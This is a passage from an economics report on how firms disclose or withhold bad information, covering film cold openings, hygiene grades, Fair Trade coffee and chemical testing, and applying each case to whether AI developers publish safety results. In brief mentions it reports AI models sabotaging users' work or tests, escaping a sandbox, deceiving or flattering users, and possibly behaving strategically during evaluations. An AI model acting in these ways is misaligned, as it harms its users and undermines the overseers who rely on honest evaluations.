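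Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios released 163 of them without showing them to critics first. Critics later ranked these films about 32 percentile points lower, on average, than films they had seen in advance.

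Cold-opened films earned 20–30% more than reviewed films of similar quality, budget, advertising and genre, or roughly $5 million to $7.5 million on the $25 million that such a film typically took. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the missing reviews, the two groups would have earned the same. Brown and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that withholding films from critics raised revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold, and a film critics would have loved would probably gain nothing from it.

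Two other findings make naivety a more likely explanation. A companion paper, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), found that people who saw cold-opened films tended to be disappointed, which suggests that they had expected something better. An earlier version of the paper, covering 856 films, found that cold-opened films earned no extra revenue from foreign cinemas or DVDs. If these films had an appeal that critics missed, they should have done unusually well there too. By the time a DVD comes out, though, buyers can read the reviews.

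Studios could apparently have withheld more films from critics before release than they did. They withheld only about 6% between 2000 and 2005, as if they expected audiences to treat missing reviews as a bad sign. The figure rose to about 18% from 2006 to 2009, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning how trusting audiences were. An AI developer might likewise become less open over time. If it publishes everything in its early system cards for fear of looking suspicious, then leaves something out and nobody reacts, it has less reason to publish everything next time.

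### Rankings, labels and hygiene grades

The best firms may also stay silent. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the websites of 240 American business schools and found that 65% mentioned at least one ranking of their MBA programmes. The schools that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked in the top ten were the least likely to mention any of five leading rankings. Schools ranked from 26th to 50th were 66 percentage points more likely to do so, and schools that were near the bottom or unranked fell in between.

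Economists call the top schools' silence countersignaling. Everyone already knows a famous school is good, so leaving out its ranking can look confident. Luca and Smith also found that schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* mentioned rankings less. A leading AI company might likewise keep customers' trust without publishing much, although being known for capable models is different from being known for safe ones.

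Schools that did mention a ranking were selective about which one they mentioned and how they described it. None of the top 50 said that they were on the Princeton Review's unordered list of good business schools, while 30% of unranked schools did. Of the schools that showed a ranking, 72% left out detail, for example by writing "top 20" when they were 20th or by not saying that a ranking covered only one region. A reader who followed Grossman's logic would assume that "top 20" meant 20th. Luca and Smith didn't study what applicants assumed, but schools would have little reason to write this way if every applicant made that assumption.

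A study by Moos looked at business school applicants. It covered 13 rankings, accreditations and league tables, and measured interest in a school by where applicants sent their admission test scores, according to Poets&Quants' *Maximizing Ranking Performance May Be a Losing Strategy for Business Schools* (2026). Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) reports that applicants could take a school's absence from a ranking as neutral, and that staying out can spare a weaker school from scrutiny. Choosing a school was one of the most expensive decisions of these applicants' lives, so they had good reason to wonder why one was missing.

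American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until a law made the labels compulsory for most products. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) compared salad dressings before and after the change. He found that under the voluntary system every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as unraveling predicts at the low-fat end of the market. But the fat content of the unlabelled dressings still varied widely, and sales of the fattest fell significantly once all dressings had to carry labels.

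That fall doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose the unlabelled dressings ranged from 10 to 20 grams of fat per serving, and careful shoppers assumed each had 15. The dressing with 20 grams would still lose customers once it was labelled, because they had assumed it had less fat. The result shows that silence can conceal differences buyers care about, even when labelling is cheap and credible.

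Inspectors in Los Angeles County had long checked restaurants' hygiene, and from January 1998 they also issued a standard grade card for the window. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others let owners decide for some months. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its inspection score before the cards were introduced. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A had 5% more revenue than one with a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.

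Hygiene improved almost as much where display was voluntary. This could mean that diners distrusted restaurants with no card in the window, which would support the unraveling argument. But Jin and Leslie warn that owners in those cities may have improved their kitchens because they expected display to become compulsory, as it soon did in most places.

Jin and Leslie also credited the cards with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, which made the scheme a famous success for disclosure. *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations in Los Angeles* put the fall at 13.1%, also by comparing the county with the rest of California. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before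 the cards arrived, so illness would have fallen anyway. They also found equally large "effects" when they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original comparison with the rest of the state, but reported that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when they compared it only with the rest of southern California. That seriously weakens the health claim. The dispute does not affect the revenue figures, which are still good evidence that diners respond to a grade they can see.

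An earlier paper by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, notes that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions for food poisoning. As a result, statistical methods that guard properly against false alarms can't detect even quite large effects. If researchers with several years of hospital records can't tell whether restaurant grading made diners safer, an ordinary diner has little chance of learning from experience what a window with no grade means. AI catastrophes would be far rarer than food poisoning, so audiences would have even less chance of learning from experience what a developer's silence means.

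### Dangers the audience hasn't thought of

In all these cases, the audience knew what might be missing, because people know that films can be bad and salad dressing can be fatty. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a product with a possible danger, such as a harmful ingredient, that some customers have never heard of. These customers read nothing into silence, because they don't know there is anything to disclose. A firm that publishes reassuring evidence wins over customers who were already worried, but also alerts some others to the danger.

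Suppose an AI developer has 100 customers, and each pays what she thinks its agent is worth. Twenty have heard that agents sometimes sabotage their users' work. They will pay $20 a month if the developer says nothing about sabotage and $28 if it publishes a good but imperfect test result. The other 80 have never heard of the problem and pay $30, but if the developer publishes, half of them will learn about sabotage and pay only $28. By publishing, the developer gains $160 a month from the worried customers and loses $80 from the others, so it publishes. If only ten customers had heard of the problem and the other 90 had not, it would gain $80 and lose $90, so it would not publish even though the result is good.

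In Li and colleagues' model, firms disclose less when more customers are unaware of a danger. A firm discloses more if it can direct the information at people who already know about the danger. An AI company can do this by briefing large customers in confidence. Worried customers then get their evidence, but unaware customers stay unaware, and nobody outside the briefing can tell what it contained.

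Public warnings about a danger can make developers more likely to disclose, even if the warnings contain no information about any particular model. Once most customers have heard that agents can sabotage their work, a developer loses little by raising the subject.

### How much AI developers leave unsaid

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company got a point only if its own publications, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had kept its promise.

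The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

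Wang and colleagues in effect treat silence as failure, much as a sceptical receiver would. But a score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the companies that signed hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A customer who saw Meta's zero could conclude that she couldn't check its security, but not that the security was poor.

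Wang and colleagues based their scoring on the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers broader questions about how companies build their models and what happens once people use them. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the fall came from harder questions and newly included companies, so not every developer had necessarily become more secretive. Still, most of the answers were missing in a year when AI companies' sales were growing quickly.

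### Late and missing safety reports

Releasing an AI model without a system card is the closest equivalent to releasing a film without reviews. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, and did not publish a card until late August.

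People who follow AI safety noticed each time, as unraveling predicts. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI, and 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. In September, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were still worried about how Google DeepMind released new models.

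Five days after xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI got the same maximum as the other three companies, which normally published model cards. The department must have chosen the companies before the launch, so the award is weak evidence of how this customer viewed the missing card, though the card's absence didn't stop the department from announcing the contract.

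A milder reaction would be hard to detect, because a new model's abilities and price affect sales far more than a document that few customers read. Brown and colleagues needed 163 cold openings to measure the effect of missing reviews, and there have been only a handful of comparable releases in AI. Customers may also have understood the omission but not minded, if they thought any danger would fall on other people.

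Companies may worry most about how regulators and legislators react. Hersey described Anthropic and OpenAI building closer relationships with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain, and saw voluntary testing as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules. A government tester who has examined a model doesn't have to guess why its system card is late, but the public still does unless the tester publishes something.

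### Whether ratings make silence visible

Experts who publish ratings could do some of this guessing for the public. Independent experts grade companies' safety practices for the AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's C+ was the best grade in the July 2025 edition. A company can't avoid such a grade by withholding information, just as none of the 16 companies could opt out of Wang and colleagues' scoring. Business school applicants could treat a missing ranking as neutral, and an index that left out uncooperative companies would likewise help those companies.

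An overall grade is a poor guide to what a company has left out. A company that tested its model and published a worrying result might get the same C as one that published nothing on the subject, and a customer who sees only the C can't tell them apart. She would learn much more from separate marks for "tested and reported", "tested but not reported" and "no sign of a test", though raters often wouldn't know whether a company in the last group belonged in the second.

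When there are several indexes, companies can also choose which one to cite. The top tens of the five main business school rankings included 15 different schools in total, so a school that did badly in one ranking could often advertise another. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83%, which sounds much better than any result in the AI Safety Index, although the two measure different things.

Jin and colleagues' experiment gives a more basic reason for doubt. An index that shows how often companies publish each kind of result resembles the summary that players saw after 45 rounds, which didn't make them more suspicious. Players became more suspicious when they saw the hidden number soon after guessing it. An index could imitate this by returning to each gap once the facts were known. If a system card had no section on sabotage, and an evaluator or a leak later revealed that the model had sabotaged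 tests, the next edition of the index could print the omission beside the finding. Readers would get fewer corrections than the players did, and much later, but they would learn what some of the silence had meant.

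## Whether customers and investors reward disclosure of risks to third parties

Even an audience that understands what a developer's silence implies puts no pressure on it to disclose unless the audience cares about the risk to third parties. Nobody has measured this audience weight, s, for AI, but experiments in shops and laboratories suggest its rough size. Customers will pay something to protect strangers, but probably too little to persuade a developer that cares only about money to publish what it knows.

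People who would pay to keep their own files private won't necessarily pay to stop a criminal attacking a hospital.

### What AI users say and do

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. The plans differed in price, whether human reviewers would read the user's conversations, whether the company would train models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. From these choices, Zou calculated that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training.

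The subscriptions were hypothetical, and the same people had been less willing to spend real money on privacy. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves, and knowledge predicted such steps better than concern did. Some customers might therefore act on information about risks to themselves if they had it.

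In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. Their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum for someone protecting their own money. But the label removed all doubt, which a real certificate for an AI model could hardly do.

People also say they want AI to be safe for others. One respondent in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) made this request of models: "Don't help terrorists". In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in several countries, people rated safety-oriented rules for AI substantially higher than innovation-oriented ones. Neither finding shows how much anyone would pay for AI that is safer for others.

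A customer can support a safety rule and still refuse to pay extra for a safer model without being a hypocrite. If she alone switches to a model that costs $5 more a month, the risk of a pandemic barely falls, whereas a law that makes everyone switch costs her the same $5 and reduces the risk much more. Support for AI regulation is therefore a poor guide to whether customers will pay more for safer models.

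### Coffee that costs a dollar more

Better evidence comes from shoppers spending their own money. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, reports two experiments in 26 American grocery stores in 2008 and 2009. The Fair Trade label certifies that poor farmers received a guaranteed minimum price, which doesn't improve the coffee's taste.

In the first experiment, the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees carried the Fair Trade label for four weeks and a similar-looking label with only the supplier's name for another four. Half of the stores started with the Fair Trade label and half with the other. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

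The researchers then kept a Fair Trade label on both coffees and compared sales at the usual price with sales at a dollar more per pound. A sign told shoppers that the extra dollar supported Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Judging by how shoppers had responded to past price changes, sales would normally have fallen by about a third. The measured change is imprecise, though, and a fall of up to 13% is also consistent with the data. When the price of the cheaper coffee rose from $10.99 to $11.99, its sales fell by 30%, while sales of the only other coffee priced at $10.99 rose by about 16%.

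In an earlier survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than half of coffee buyers said they would pay at least an extra dollar a pound for Fair Trade. The store results suggest that some of them would, but ethical goods still have a small share of most markets. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, note the same contrast in clothing, where shoppers say they care deeply about sweatshops but buy few clothes with a fair-labour label.

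Unlike customers of an AI company, coffee buyers could rely on an independent body that had inspected the farms and a label that summarized its verdict in two words. The experiment also doesn't show how shoppers would treat a seller who admitted that some of its farmers were badly paid, which is closer to what a developer does when it publishes an alarming test result.

### A market with bystanders

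*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) describes a laboratory market in Zurich in which trade could hurt someone who took no part in it. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who played 24 rounds for real money. The product came in two versions, both worth 50 units to the buyer. The seller could spend 10 units to make a harmless one, or nothing to make one whose sale took 60 units from a bystander.

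The harmless version made up 44% of sales, though nobody would have traded it if everyone had cared only about money. Its share didn't decline significantly over time. On average, buyers paid 2.7 units more for it in the first six rounds and 4.8 more in the last six. Adding two more sellers pushed prices down but didn't reduce the harmless version's share.

These figures give a rough estimate of s. Buyers paid 4.8 units to prevent 60 units of harm, or about 0.08 per unit. In the running example, where each point of safety prevents one unit of harm, s would be 0.08. A disclosure cost of 1 would then keep every score below 25 hidden, and a cost of 4 would hide them all.

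AI customers may well care less about harm to third parties than the laboratory buyers did. Those buyers knew that a harmful purchase would certainly cost another participant 60 units, whereas a customer who cancels a chatbot subscription makes a disaster only slightly less likely. The number and dispersion of an AI disaster's victims might matter less. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes a successful 2019 repeat of the experiment, which found only a slight difference between concentrating the harm and spreading it.

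Buyers also showed less concern for third parties when they had to look for the information. In one version of the game, they saw only prices at first but could click a button to learn which products were harmful. They clicked 73% of the time when clicking was free and 42% when it cost 1 unit, a fiftieth of what the product was worth to them. Those who didn't look usually bought the harmful version. A system card is free to download, but reading two hundred pages takes a customer far more effort than clicking a button.

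Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. *Do markets erode social responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2013), a later version of the paper, added a comparison with China. Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others in individual choices outside a market, but harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets than in the Swiss ones.

### Business customers and insurers

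Business customers matter more than these shoppers to some developers. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios said Anthropic was ahead of its rivals largely because it focused early on business customers. These customers' contracts are mostly private, so outsiders rarely learn what safety evidence they asked for. A business has one reason to care about strangers that a household lacks, because a stranger hurt by its AI agent may sue the business.

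Insurance would normally weaken that reason, but insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November a growing number of general liability policies, which pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property, had AI exclusions, and that most clients hadn't checked their cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

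A business that discovers it has no insurance cover might ask its AI supplier for better test results, or might instead ask the supplier to promise to pay for any losses. According to Sellers, Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit. A customer with such a promise has less reason to ask how dangerous the model is, as long as it believes the developer could pay.

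The filing also reported rising costs for directors' insurance. Investors can sue directors who mislead them, so the directors' insurers have a reason to ask what a company knows and hasn't published. That could put pressure on developers to disclose dangers, but only those that could cost investors money.

### What companies tell investors

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so companies should be warning about harm to third parties in their filings if investors care about it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do.

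Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. AI models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked samples of both mostly agreed with the classifications. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers counted an incident as disclosed if the company named that type of risk beforehand or in its next regular filing.

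| Type of incident | Number | Company had already named the risk | Company named it before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security weaknesses | 796 | 62% | 67% |
| Social harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 169 | 1% | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 45% | 50% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning before or afterwards.

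Companies have become more forthcoming overall. The share of incidents whose risk they never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But they have still missed 96% of social harms since the start of 2024. Companies that name very few risks don't fully explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, companies appeared to have warned of 29% of social harms in advance, compared with the actual 1%.

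Allmendinger and colleagues infer that companies report a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain, sue or leave, but no particular person has a claim when disinformation damages public debate. Companies disclosed fewer than half of privacy and discrimination incidents, and a far smaller share of social harms. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore want public authorities to hold companies accountable, for example through fines, so that harm to the public becomes a risk for investors. They also support requiring companies to report harm that outsiders suffer, even when it costs the company nothing.

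The inference is plausible but not proven. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost, so some companies may have concealed risks that mattered to investors. Companies may also deny that some of these events were harms. For example, a search engine change that ruins one publisher may help another, though nobody defends a chatbot that tells a student to die.

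Cyberattacks and weapons were among the risks that companies disclosed most often, but this is weak evidence that companies inform investors about catastrophic misuse. Malicious use made up 43% of all incidents and only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the records often named no company. A match also required only a general warning, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. An investor can't learn from a warning that AI "could be misused" whether a particular model failed a bioweapons test.

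OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the matched incidents because they weren't filing as listed companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Investors respond to risks that could hurt the company. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies*, studied American annual reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that firms that disclosed more AI risks had more volatile share prices. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk. Companies can therefore benefit from disclosing a risk, but a vague disclosure may help them as much as a detailed one.

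### Why a developer would publish bad results

If s is as low as 0.08 for dangers to third parties, developers should publish very little about them. Yet Anthropic reported how often Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, and OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to the Hugging Face breach. Outside pressure explains some of this openness. OpenAI did not explain why it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra until a newspaper had the story, and investors could sue Anthropic if its IPO filing left out a serious risk. Developers published other bad results without such pressure, and there are three main explanations for this.

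One reason customers may reward disclosure of risks to third parties is that it suggests the firm is trustworthy in other ways. A customer may not care much about sandbox escapes, but she may reason that a company honest enough to report them will also be honest about her own data. Suppose half of developers are careful and half are careless, and 60% of the careful ones publish a bad result in a given year, compared with 10% of the careless ones. A developer that publishes one then has an 86% chance of being careful. If careful developers average 70 for reliability and careless ones 30, customers' estimate of its reliability rises from 50 to 64. Customers pay for reliability, so the developer can profit from disclosing a risk to third parties.

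This works only as long as careless developers don't copy it by disclosing something trivial. Zou's survey also gives some reason to doubt that ordinary customers reason this way. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% of non-users for ChatGPT. Among Claude's own users, the figure was 76%. If Anthropic's published reports had persuaded the public, more non-users should have trusted Claude. Security teams and researchers, who read the reports, may respond differently.

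A second explanation is that disclosing a danger advertises a model's capability. This could account for Anthropic's announcement about Mythos and OpenAI's about its "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It could also account for disclosing a sandbox escape, which takes some skill. It can't account for a developer volunteering that its model lies to users, because customers don't want a model that lies to them.

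The third reason to disclose is that staff and founders care about the danger and will give up some profit to warn people. Sellers in Bartling and Weber's experiment behaved like this. The harmless version of the product cost 10 units more to make but sold for only about 5 more, so those who sold it gave up roughly 5 units on each sale. But acting on conscience means giving up far less money in a laboratory than when a launch worth billions is at stake. Concern among staff can also give a company a commercial reason to disclose, if candour helps it to recruit.

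| Explanation | Dangerous skills | Faults that show no skill | If publishing starts to cost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour is good news | Published | Published | Developer stops |
| Danger advertises capability | Published | Withheld | Developer stops |
| Staff and founders care | Published, perhaps without details | Published | Developer continues, at least for a while |

The capability explanation is probably enough to account for most cyberattack results. The other two explanations are harder to separate, because outsiders can see whether a developer would stop being open only once openness loses it business. Anthropic has published many unfavourable findings while approaching a valuation of $1 trillion, so its record doesn't show what it would do if publishing them lost it business.

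An experiment could measure directly whether customers reward disclosure. Researchers could offer business buyers real discounts on rival models and randomly assign each buyer to read one of three things about one of the models: no safety report, a report of a dangerous skill, or a report of a fault such as lying to users. If buyers paid more after reading about the fault than after reading nothing, they would be rewarding candour. If they paid more only after reading about the skill, the report would be attracting them by showing how capable the model is. If neither report raised the price they would pay, a developer that kept publishing faults would need some other motive, such as the concern of its staff.

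A stock market listing would be another test of whether the founders' concern explains Anthropic's openness. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to keep short-term profit from overriding its safety mission. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* expects a listing to make the company choose between putting shareholders first and creating a dual-class share structure, which typically gives insiders extra votes. If the founders' concern does explain the openness, Anthropic should publish fewer embarrassing results as outside shareholders gain influence, and keep publishing them if the founders retain control. Its system cards would be the best evidence, because a listed company has to disclose more in its financial filings whatever its founders believe.

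## Whether firms have avoided tests to avoid bad results

A system card can report only tests the developer ran. Economic models predict that some companies will skip a test when a bad result would hurt them. Lawyers have argued for decades that American chemical makers did this.

### Chemicals nobody tested

In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated that no toxicity information was available for about 80% of 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals on the American market, although a basic screening took only one or two laboratory tests. Wendy Wagner thought these figures were still roughly right when she wrote *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), which argued that manufacturers had good legal reasons to stay ignorant.

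Someone who develops cancer and sues a chemical maker has to produce research showing that the chemical can cause her disease. Her exposure may have happened decades earlier, and she can't afford to fund the studies herself. If the manufacturer hasn't done them either, she usually has no case. A manufacturer that tests its product and finds a danger gives her lawyers the evidence they need.

Suppose a chemical will earn its maker $80 million and has a 10% chance of doing $500 million of harm. If it is harmful and nobody has tested it, the victims have a 5% chance of winning full damages, so the maker expects to pay $25 million and keep $55 million. If the maker's own test shows the harm, the victims' chance rises to 60%. The maker would then expect to pay $300 million, so it withdraws the product and earns nothing. Testing therefore has a 10% chance of costing the maker $55 million, or $5.5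 million on average. The test itself costs $3 million, so testing leaves the maker $8.5 million worse off on average, even though it would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

Customers don't push firms to test because, as Wagner observes, they assume most products are safe and can seldom connect an illness with something they used long ago. A firm that tests also shares the benefit of a favourable result with every other firm that sells the same chemical.

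The Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, may have given companies more reason to avoid testing. As the law stood when Wagner wrote, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and hand over any safety tests it had. It also had to report any information suggesting a substantial risk, but it had no general duty to test. The EPA could order tests only if it found that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or might expose many people. A company that reported a worrying result could expect a demand for more tests or long proceedings over restrictions, while a company that knew nothing about a chemical's risks would probably face neither. Wagner credits part of this argument to the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, who in 1989 described toxicity data as a negative feature of a product.

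Only about 17% of the notices that companies sent to the EPA contained any information on long-term safety. Wagner concluded from this that the reporting duty at least did not encourage research. Wagner cites no comparison of testing before and after the duty began, so the figure can't show that the duty reduced testing.

The National Research Council found no toxicity information for 78% of unregulated chemicals made in quantities of at least a million pounds a year, and for 76% of those made in smaller quantities. Cost could explain some of the missing tests, since studies of cancer and birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 per chemical in 1982. But a large producer can spread the cost of a test over many more sales, so if cost were the main obstacle, the chemicals made in large quantities should have been better tested. Large producers also have more to fear from a bad result, because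 their chemicals could harm more people.

Some companies may have left a product untested without ever deciding to. Wagner cites a study of nine manufacturers by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that different departments handled different parts of a product's design, so executives could wrongly assume that someone else had checked its safety. This leaves no test results, just as deliberate avoidance does.

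### Asbestos and tobacco

Internal papers give more evidence of motive. On 7 March 1957, a committee of the American asbestos textile makers' trade association voted against paying for cancer research, according to The History of Asbestos Podcast's *The Asbestos Textile Institute*. The committee gave three reasons: others were already studying the question, the research would "stir up a hornet's nest", and the evidence was too thin to justify it. A law firm that represents asbestos victims sponsors the podcast, so its account needs some caution. Even on that account, only the second reason is fear of what the research would find, and a company could give either of the others honestly.

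The industry did not always refuse. According to the minutes of another Asbestos Textile Institute meeting, Kenneth Smith, medical director of the asbestos company Johns-Manville, strongly urged a study of lung cancer among the industry's workers. Pennsylvania's compensation board had just ruled against a company in a case its referee called "asbestos-cancer", relying on work by Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute. Smith said he had no evidence that asbestosis and cancer were unrelated, and wanted information to combat what he called "derogatory literature". The institute's board approved a preliminary survey. The year is illegible on the surviving scan, so it isn't clear whether the approval came before or after the refusal.

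Tobacco companies allegedly avoided tests collectively. In 1968, Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, wrote a memo urging the company to do biological research on its own cigarettes. According to SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, the memo alludes to a rumoured "gentleman's agreement" among the big American tobacco companies not to do such research in-house. Such an agreement would protect them all, because a good result for one company could make smokers wonder about the others' cigarettes.

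Smith and Wakeham both wanted research after outsiders had published damaging findings. Wakeham wrote that the company needed its own data to "counteract" conclusions from public health studies. Having no data had protected these firms only while nobody else was doing the research. Once a government scientist's findings could win a worker's compensation claim, a company without its own data had no evidence to rebut them.

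Research that a company commissions to rebut its critics may not be very informative. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, describes companies that have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the science on which lawsuits depend. Such a company can fund a lot of research and still avoid the experiment most relevant to its liability.

### Applying the history to AI

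In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify what AI developers could do with evidence of risk. Of the four practices they distinguish, only "information generation" involves avoiding tests.

| Practice | What the firm controls | How an AI developer might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | What research happens, and how | Never test whether a model will sabotage its users' work |
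| Information visibility | Who sees the results, inside and outside the firm | Run the test and show the result to only a few executives |
| Perceived credibility | How far people trust the evidence | Attack an outside researcher's methods |
| Information acknowledgment | Whether the firm recognises the risk | Discuss a danger but never record it as one |

The distinction matters because a rule against one practice may encourage another. For instance, a duty to publish every result may lead a developer to choose easier tests.

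Much of what critics call secrecy in AI is a problem of visibility, meaning that outsiders can't see whether a firm has tested its system. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that was sometimes deceptive or aggressive with users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes Microsoft for never publishing a report on what happened. Outsiders can't tell from Microsoft's silence whether it had tested for this behaviour before the launch or, if it had, what it found.

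In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company's tests had given mixed signals before the release. That looks more like haste than avoidance, since OpenAI had some warning and released the update anyway. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which limited what testers could find. But the company could have skipped the tests, and it held back a useful model for that day to run them.

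Some of the tests that Bowen and colleagues found missing from companies' reports may never have taken place. But none of these episodes shows a developer declining to run a test because it feared the result.

Ignorance may also give AI developers less legal protection than it gave chemical makers. Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the logs may show what it did, whether or not anyone had tested it. A gradual harm, such as a chatbot worsening its users' depression, is much closer to the chemical cases. If the company never studied that effect, victims would struggle to prove it.

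### Telling avoidance from haste, cost and ignorance of method

Developers have several ordinary reasons to skip a test. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety practices. Such a company might skip a test to save time rather than to avoid a bad result. Another may have no test worth running. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* predicts that evaluations will become uninformative if they ignore the possibility that a model behaves strategically.

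Wagner helps separate inability from unwillingness by distinguishing questions about a chemical that science cannot answer in practice from "preventable" gaps, which a reasonable investment in research would fill. An example of the first kind is whether a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require six million rodents, half of them exposed to the chemical. The National Research Council made preventable gaps easier to identify by listing 33 standard tests and stating how few were enough for a first screening. If AI experts agreed on a similar minimum for, say, help with biological weapons, a developer that had not met it could no longer blame the lack of a method.

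| Reason for a missing test | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | The developer skips cheap tests if it would have to report the results, or stops after an early bad sign |
| Haste | All testing shrinks before a launch, and the developer finishes it later |
| Cost | The developer skips expensive tests on every subject, and runs them if somebody else pays |
| Lack of method | Academic and government testers can't do it either, and the developer adopts a good test when one appears |

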